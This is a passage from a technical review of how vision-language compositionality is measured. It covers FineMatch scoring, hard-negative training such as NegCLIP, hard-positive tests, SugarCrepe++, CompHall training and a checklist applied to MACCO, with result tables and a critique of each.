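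Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that larger models won't remove the mismatch between images and text. They collected pictures for word analogies such as king and queen, man and woman. Text models ranked the right answer in their top ten in over 75% of cases, and vision models in under 45%. They conclude that no linear map can translate fully between the two. A single matrix can still repair colour binding for a few simple shapes, but that is a much narrower task. The analogies also include countries and cities, which are hard to photograph, so the result is weak evidence about binding in particular.

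### Following a generative model's steps

Generative models don't reduce the image to one vector, so their errors need a different analysis. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (Gupta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used GQA, a set of questions about photographs with the reasoning steps listed for each. For example, "Is the object to the left of the red chair made of wood?" requires finding the chair, moving to the object on its left and checking the material. The paper tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, on 500 questions for each of seven kinds of step. The model answered 44.8% correctly in the relation group, 60.4% in the group for finding an object, and 86.4% in the group for checking a property or relation.

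One test of whether the model had used the right object was to overwrite its internal representation of that part of the image and measure how much the probability of the correct answer fell. In the object-finding group, the drop was about twice as large when the model had answered correctly as when it had not, which suggests that many errors came from missing the object. In the relation group, the drop was slightly larger for wrong answers, so the model had apparently located the object and made its mistake afterwards.

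The relation effect is small, and neither effect appeared in a repeat of the analysis on LLaVA-1.5-7B. High accuracy was also not always a sign of recognition. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 90.0% on questions that select objects by an attribute, but it kept about two thirds of that accuracy when a gray image or random noise replaced the photograph.

### Asking which phrase is wrong

A tester can also ask a generative model to point out the error. In FineMatch (Hua, Shi and colleagues, 2024), each caption contains zero to three errors. The model has to name each wrong phrase, classify it as an entity, attribute, relation or number, and correct it. The earlier FOIL benchmark also included the tasks of finding and replacing the wrong word, but with one wrong noun per caption. People checked all 5,000 of FineMatch's test items.

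Each reported error earns up to 1 point: 0.2 for the right class, 0.4 for a phrase close to the reference and 0.4 for a correction with a similar meaning. If the total is below a threshold, the report counts as unmatched and earns nothing. The score for a caption is

(average points per reported error) × (matched errors) / (reported + actual − matched errors)

Suppose a caption has two errors and the model describes one of them perfectly. Its score is 1 × 1/2 = 0.50. If it also reports an error that isn't there, the average drops to 0.5 and the fraction to 1/3, so the score falls to 0.17. Because a false alarm lowers both factors, a model that reports fewer errors can outscore one that finds just as many real ones.

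People scored 89.2 out of 100. GPT-4V, a leading model of the time, scored 21.6 after seeing a few examples, while LLaVA-1.6-13B scored 67.3 after training on 43,906 similar items. The gap between trained and untrained models probably exaggerates the difference in understanding, because training also teaches a model how the benchmark words its phrases and corrections, and there may be several valid ways to correct a caption. When people rated the corrections from 1 to 5, GPT-4V's averaged 3.27 and those of LLaVA-1.5-13B, another trained model, averaged 4.15.

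An answer in this format gives the tester more information than a choice between two captions. If a model reads "a girl in black facing a man in white" and reports that the girl wears white and the man black, it has recognised the colours and attached them to the right people. If it reports no error, the tester still doesn't know why. Asking separately what colour the girl and the man are wearing would help to find out. Two right answers would point to a failure to combine the parts, while a wrong answer would point to a failure that occurs even without the full caption.

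## Judging gains from training on hard negatives

A developer whose model confuses "a girl in white facing a man in black" with the colour-swapped version can train it on such pairs. The best-known model trained this way is NegCLIP, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues released with ARO. They trained CLIP further on COCO captions and edited copies of them. NegCLIP and its successors score well above CLIP on many compositional tests, but they may have learned to recognise edited captions without learning what the captions mean.

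### What the training rewards

Training on hard negatives adds edited captions to the batch of captions that CLIP normally has to tell apart. For image *I*ᵢ with caption *c*ᵢ, it reduces the loss

−log [ exp(*s*(*I*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ) / τ) / (Σ exp(*s*(*I*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ) / τ) + Σ exp(*s*(*I*ᵢ, *c*′ⱼ) / τ)) ]

The first sum runs over all true captions in the batch and the second over their edited copies *c*′ⱼ. Suppose τ is 0.01, the true caption scores 0.31, and 255 captions of other images score 0.15 each. Without edited captions, the loss is about 0.00003, so the model has almost nothing to learn from this image. Adding one edited caption with a score of 0.30 raises the loss to 0.31, and the model has to separate the two captions to reduce it.

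Later methods mostly changed the edits. SVLC uses rules and language models to replace single phrases. DAC uses the same edits and adds several new descriptions of each image. CE-CLIP keeps NegCLIP's edits but adds two terms to the loss.

Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* that this kind of training allows a shortcut. Every edit the model sees makes the caption false, so the model can reduce the loss either by checking "black" against the girl's clothes or by giving a low score to any caption that looks edited.

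### Testing NegCLIP on SugarCrepe

Hsieh and colleagues trained three versions of NegCLIP, each on one kind of rule-based edit, and tested them on SugarCrepe and on rule-based captions in the style of ARO and CREPE. Both tests used COCO's true captions and had two options per item. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Further training of CLIP ViT-B/32 | Rule-made replace | Rule-made swap | Rule-made negate | SugarCrepe replace | SugarCrepe swap | SugarCrepe add |
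|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 71.6 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 63.3 | 75.1 |
| COCO, no hard negatives | 77.1 | 68.8 | 61.2 | 84.8 | 70.8 | 85.6 |
| COCO and replaced words | 94.5 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 | 74.9 | 90.2 |
| COCO and swapped words | 82.9 | 94.5 | 77.6 | 85.5 | 76.2 | 86.6 |
| COCO and negation | 77.2 | 68.9 | 99.5 | 85.0 | 70.3 | 85.8 |
| People | 95.3 | 100 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 99.5 | 99.0 |

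The version trained on replaced words almost matched people on replacements generated by rules, but it was 10 points behind people on SugarCrepe's replacements and 25 points behind on SugarCrepe's swaps. Training on negation raised accuracy on negated captions by 38 points over the COCO-only model but changed SugarCrepe scores by about half a point at most, so the model may have learned little more than to reject captions with "no" or "not".

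Training CLIP on hard negatives made by replacing words raised its score on SugarCrepe's swaps by 11.6 points, but the COCO-only row shows that training on COCO captions without hard negatives accounts for 7.6 of those points. Familiarity with the style of COCO captions may explain some of that 7.6-point gain.

Testing a model on a different type of edit is not a sufficient check if the same program makes both the training and test edits. The version trained on replaced words scored 90.0% on rule-made swaps, which it had never seen, but only 74.9% on swaps made by ChatGPT. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the models learned to exploit flaws in the rule-made captions. The remaining gains of 4 to 5 points on SugarCrepe may be genuine, although SugarCrepe also has text clues.

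### Edits that leave the caption true

Kamath and colleagues tested for the shortcut with hard positives, captions that are slightly reworded but still true of the image. A model that has learned to treat edits as errors should reject these too.

| Edit | True caption | Hard negative | Hard positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation replaced | cutting board next to pan | cutting board far from pan | cutting board near pan |
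| Attribute replaced | red glove | blue glove | crimson glove |
| Words or phrases swapped | the crouched cat and the open door | the open cat and the crouched door | the open door and the crouched cat |

The 28,748 swap items come from ARO's attribute test and the 27,443 replacement items from VL-CheckList. Each item has one hard negative and one hard positive, which makes 112,382 additional captions. For the replacements, the researchers took the ten most common words of each type, dropped those that had no substitute, and wrote one fixed substitute for each of the rest. This left 14 relations and 24 attributes.

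An item counts as correct if both true captions outscore the false one:

*s*(*I*, *c*) > *s*(*I*, *c*′) and *s*(*I*, *c*⁺) > *s*(*I*, *c*′)

Here *c* is the original caption, *c*⁺ the hard positive and *c*′ the hard negative. The two true captions may have different scores. Guessing gives 33.3% under this rule and 50% without a hard positive.

| Model | Replace, two captions | Replace, three captions | Swap, two captions | Swap, three captions |
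|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 61.6% | 46.8% | 60.5% | 49.6% |
| NegCLIP | 68.6% | 52.1% | 70.9% | 56.7% |
| SVLC | 76.6% | 44.5% | 72.4% | 61.6% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 72.0% | 61.1% |
| Kamath and colleagues, hard negatives only | 73.9% | 55.7% | 74.3% | 60.5% |
| Kamath and colleagues, both kinds | 69.0% | 58.0% | 73.2% | 61.1% |
| People | 97% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

The human figures come from two experts who ranked 100 items of each kind. These figures average 99%, which Kamath and colleagues report as human performance.

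Adding hard positives lowered CLIP's accuracy by an average of 12.9 points, but it also lowered the accuracy expected from random guessing by 16.7 points. CLIP's chance-corrected score is 22% on both versions of the test, so the stricter scoring rule can account for the entire drop, which the researchers present as a failure of CLIP.

That explanation doesn't work for DAC-LLM, the version of DAC that takes its extra captions from a language model. Its accuracy on replacements fell by 38.7 points before the correction, and from 75% to 23% after it. Its 26-point lead over CLIP shrank to 2 points, and SVLC ended up below CLIP. DAC-LLM ranked the false caption between the two true ones in 40.1% of the replacement items, compared with 23.2% for CLIP.

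The average similarity scores for replacements are consistent with the shortcut. CLIP gave 0.234 to the original captions, 0.226 to the hard negatives and 0.229 to the hard positives. DAC-LLM gave the same three groups 0.160, 0.134 and 0.131, so it scored true rewordings slightly lower than false ones. It also scored the original captions much lower than CLIP did, which would matter to anyone filtering image-caption pairs with a fixed cutoff.

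Unusual words may explain some of the effect. Colours make up 81% of the attribute items, and their substitutes include "ivory", "ebony" and "sapphire", which people seldom use to describe toilets, socks and shirts. A few substitutes are also doubtful, such as "cloud on top of hill" for "cloud above hill". But CLIP was much less affected by the same captions, so the training must at least have made the models more sensitive to such wording.

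The gains from training held up better on the swaps, which introduce no new words. DAC-LLM and CLIP each lost 10.9 points, so DAC-LLM stayed 11.5 points ahead. Kamath and colleagues' evidence that models that learn to score one kind of edited caption lower will do the same for another kind is also thin. Models trained on replacements ranked the false caption between the two true ones in 23.2% of swap items on average, compared with 21.7% for CLIP.

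### Training on both kinds

Kamath and colleagues then trained CLIP on 591,753 COCO captions, each with a hard negative from CREPE's rules and a hard positive written by the language model LLaMA 2, for a total of 1,775,259 captions. Accuracy with all three captions was 2.3 points higher for replacements and 0.6 points higher for swaps than with training on hard negatives alone. The two-caption scores fell, so a benchmark without hard positives would have ranked the better model lower.

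The improvement was limited to attributes. With three captions, accuracy on replaced attributes rose from 60.8% to 67.7%, while accuracy on replaced relations went from 52.6% to 51.9%. Adding more hard positives for relations made no significant difference, even though LLaMA 2 had mostly reworded objects and rarely relations.

Hard positives have to be small edits of the right form. SVLC's developers also trained a version on looser paraphrases. It scored 45.0% on replacements, about the same as SVLC, but 45.4% on swaps, 16 points below SVLC. When Kamath and colleagues trained on hard positives and hard negatives of the swap form only, accuracy on replacements was 6 points lower than with both forms. A model trained on hard positives alone made the opposite mistake, treating edits as harmless, and scored 49.8% on replacements and 51.2% on swaps.

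### SugarCrepe++

SugarCrepe++ applies the same rule to SugarCrepe's replacements and swaps. *CORE* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare embedding models, which encode image and text separately as CLIP does, with rerankers, which process both together. The table shows its results from September 2026. Random guessing would score 33.3%.

| Model | Kind | Replace | Swap | Average over five types |
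|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegCLIP | Embedding | 54.0% | 40.6% | 48.6% |
| Triplet-CLIP | Embedding | 65.0% | 40.9% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | Embedding | 79.4% | 55.7% | 69.9% |
| CORE-Embed-8B | Embedding | 81.8% | 63.6% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Generative | 84.0% | 72.6% | 79.4% |
| CORE-Reranker-8B | Reranker | 90.4% | 83.2% | 87.5% |

NegCLIP scored 75.3% on SugarCrepe's swaps. After correction for guessing, that is 51%, compared with 11% on SugarCrepe++. Most of its apparent skill at swaps therefore disappears when it also has to match a paraphrase to the image.

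Song and colleagues also report 27.4% for SigLIP 2, which is below chance, and suggest that its training objective caused this. An error in how they ran the model seems more likely, because SigLIP 2 scored only 2.5% on a retrieval task in the same comparison but 84.4% on SugarCrepe in Gandhi and colleagues' tests.

CORE uses hard negative images for training. For each query, an image generator makes five pictures, ranging from a full match through wrong attributes and wrong objects to an unrelated scene. Ordinary contrastive training on these pictures lowered the 2-billion-parameter embedding model's SugarCrepe++ score from 64.5% to 62.8%, and also lowered its scores on two other benchmarks. Training the model to reproduce a reranker's graded scores for the same pictures raised its SugarCrepe++ score to 69.6%. The graded scores may have helped because they reflect how wrong each picture is,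 while the contrastive loss treats a wrong colour and an unrelated scene alike.

### What CompHall's training questions taught

Chodavarapu trained three generative models on 1,996 CompHall questions. The score *s* of an answer is the average log-probability of its tokens. One part of the loss penalises either of a question's two wrong answers if it comes within 0.5 of the right one:

½ Σ max(0, 0.5 − *s*(right) + *s*(wrong))

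The first version of the code averaged over the entire input, 96.7% of which was placeholders for pieces of the image. The scores of right and wrong answers differed by only 0.004 on average, so this part of the loss carried almost no information about the answers. Scoring only the answer tokens increased the difference to 0.83.

LLaVA-NeXT's overall score on CompHall barely changed after the faulty training, from 53.0% to 52.5%, so the fault was not visible in that score. But on CV-Bench, which has different images and question writers, the model's counting accuracy fell from 63.1% to 12.6%, well below the 23% expected from guessing.

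With the corrected loss, Chodavarapu trained each model three times on all four question types, three times without the spatial questions and three times on the spatial questions alone. The table shows the average accuracy on CV-Bench's spatial questions. Each question has two options, and the models answered it with the options in both orders.

| Training questions | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Idefics2-8B |
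|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 62.8% | 63.8% |
| All four types | 60.8% | 85.9% | 69.8% |
| All except spatial | 57.6% | 66.1% | 66.1% |
| Spatial only | 64.5% | 87.1% | 68.7% |

LLaVA-NeXT's 23-point gain evidently depends on spatial training questions. The gain also depends on the image, because accuracy stayed near 50% when a gray picture replaced it. The model learned more than the right answer words, since training only on questions whose answer was "left" or "right" raised its accuracy on "above" and "below" from 65.4% to 78.8%, about two thirds of the gain from training on all the spatial questions.

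After training on all four types, LLaVA-NeXT gained 6.9 points on CompHall, but the gain did not extend far beyond that benchmark's questions. Its score on CV-Bench's counting questions rose from 63.1% to 64.2%, and it did not improve on true-or-false statements about spatial relations.

The controls also changed the interpretation of the other models' results. In CV-Bench's own option order, LLaVA-1.5 seemed to gain 6.7 points, twice its gain over both orders, and Idefics2 seemed to gain only 0.8. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on CompHall's spatial questions rose from 41.2% to 47.3%, but the trained model scored 48.0% when given a gray image instead. It also became more inclined to say that absent objects were present, and its share of "yes" answers on the hardest part of POPE rose from 43% to 62%.

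The hard negatives may not have caused any of these gains. LLaVA-1.5 scored 51.3% on CompHall when trained only to produce the right answers, and 51.5% when trained with the full loss, which also uses wrong answers. Chodavarapu did not repeat this comparison for LLaVA-NeXT, so that model's large gain could also come from the right answers alone.

### A checklist for a claimed improvement

Every check needs a control model that had the same additional training on the same true captions, but without the new method. A comparison with only the original CLIP can't separate the method's effects from those of ordinary training on COCO.

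1. **A different edit form.** Use edits that the training did not include and that another program or person wrote. CS-CLIP's gain on half-truths has not passed this check.
2. **Hard positives.** Require both true captions to outscore the false one, give the guessing level, and report replacements and swaps separately.
3. **A blind run.** Test the model before and after training with a gray or noise image. If the score rises by the same amount without the picture, the model has probably learned something about the text.
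4. **An independent benchmark.** Choose one with other images and question writers, and ask two-option questions in both orders. A benchmark with short and full captions, such as SCoDA, can also show whether the model got better at recognising parts or at combining them.
5. **Several seeds.** Train at least three times with different random seeds and report the average and the spread instead of the best run.
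6. **General retrieval accuracy.** Include images unlike the training data. With training on both kinds, Kamath and colleagues' model found the right COCO image for a caption in 49.7% of cases, up from 30.5% for CLIP, but the control reached 50.3%. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 63.3% to 49.9%, with the control at 53.2%.

### Applying it to MACCO

*Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* introduces MACCO, a method that avoids edited captions. It hides the relation and attribute words in a caption and trains CLIP to recover them from the image. It also hides the matching image regions and trains CLIP to recover them from the caption. MACCO still uses some negatives, because the captions with hidden words also serve as extra wrong options in the contrastive loss. The control had ordinary further training on the same COCO data.

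| Test | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Control | MACCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SugarCrepe, replaced relations | 68.9% | 71.1% | 77.1% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped attributes | 63.5% | 70.3% | 70.0% |
| SugarCrepe, average over seven types | 72.7% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| ARO, word order | 54.1% | 49.1% | 76.0% |
| Replacements, two captions | 63.2% | 62.3% | 68.3% |
| Replacements with hard positives | 47.2% | 48.3% | 48.5% |
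| Swaps, two captions | 61.0% | 63.9% | 66.1% |
| Swaps with hard positives | 49.7% | 48.4% | 53.8% |
| Winoground, group score | 9.4% | 5.9% | 8.2% |
| Image classification, 11 datasets | 59.5% | 57.9% | 58.0% |

MACCO's training included no replaced or swapped words, so all of SugarCrepe counts as an edit form not seen in training. MACCO scored 8 points higher than CLIP on SugarCrepe, but less than 2 points higher than the control. Most of the gain over the control came from replaced relations and added attributes, and scores on swapped attributes did not improve.

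When hard positives were added, MACCO's lead over the control fell from 6 points to 0.2 on replacements, where the model also had to accept a synonym, but grew from 2.2 points to 5.4 on swaps. The paper presents both results as evidence of robustness, but only the swap result supports that. Although MACCO was trained without edited captions, it still had the weakness that Kamath and colleagues found in models trained on them.

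The largest gain in the table is on ARO's word-order items, most of which text-only systems can solve, but the paper includes no blind run to check for this. MACCO's text encoder also improved on tests of sentence structure. MACCO's 27-point lead over the control may therefore come largely from recognising well-formed English.

On Winoground, MACCO solved about nine more groups than the control and five fewer than the original CLIP. All three models scored below the 16.7% expected from random guessing. When trained on about 100,000 web images instead of COCO, MACCO beat the control by only 1.1 points on SugarCrepe.

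MACCO does well on the fifth check. Over four seeds, it averaged 76.1% on SugarCrepe's relations, with a standard deviation of about 1 point, while the control averaged 71.1%. This gain is clearly not due to a lucky run, although the main results come from a run that scored a point above average. On attributes, its average lead over the control was 1.0 point.

To measure general ability, the paper reports image classification instead of retrieval. MACCO scored 1.5 points lower than CLIP, and the control lost almost the same amount, so the method itself accounts for little of the drop. MACCO has not yet been compared with the control on ordinary image search.
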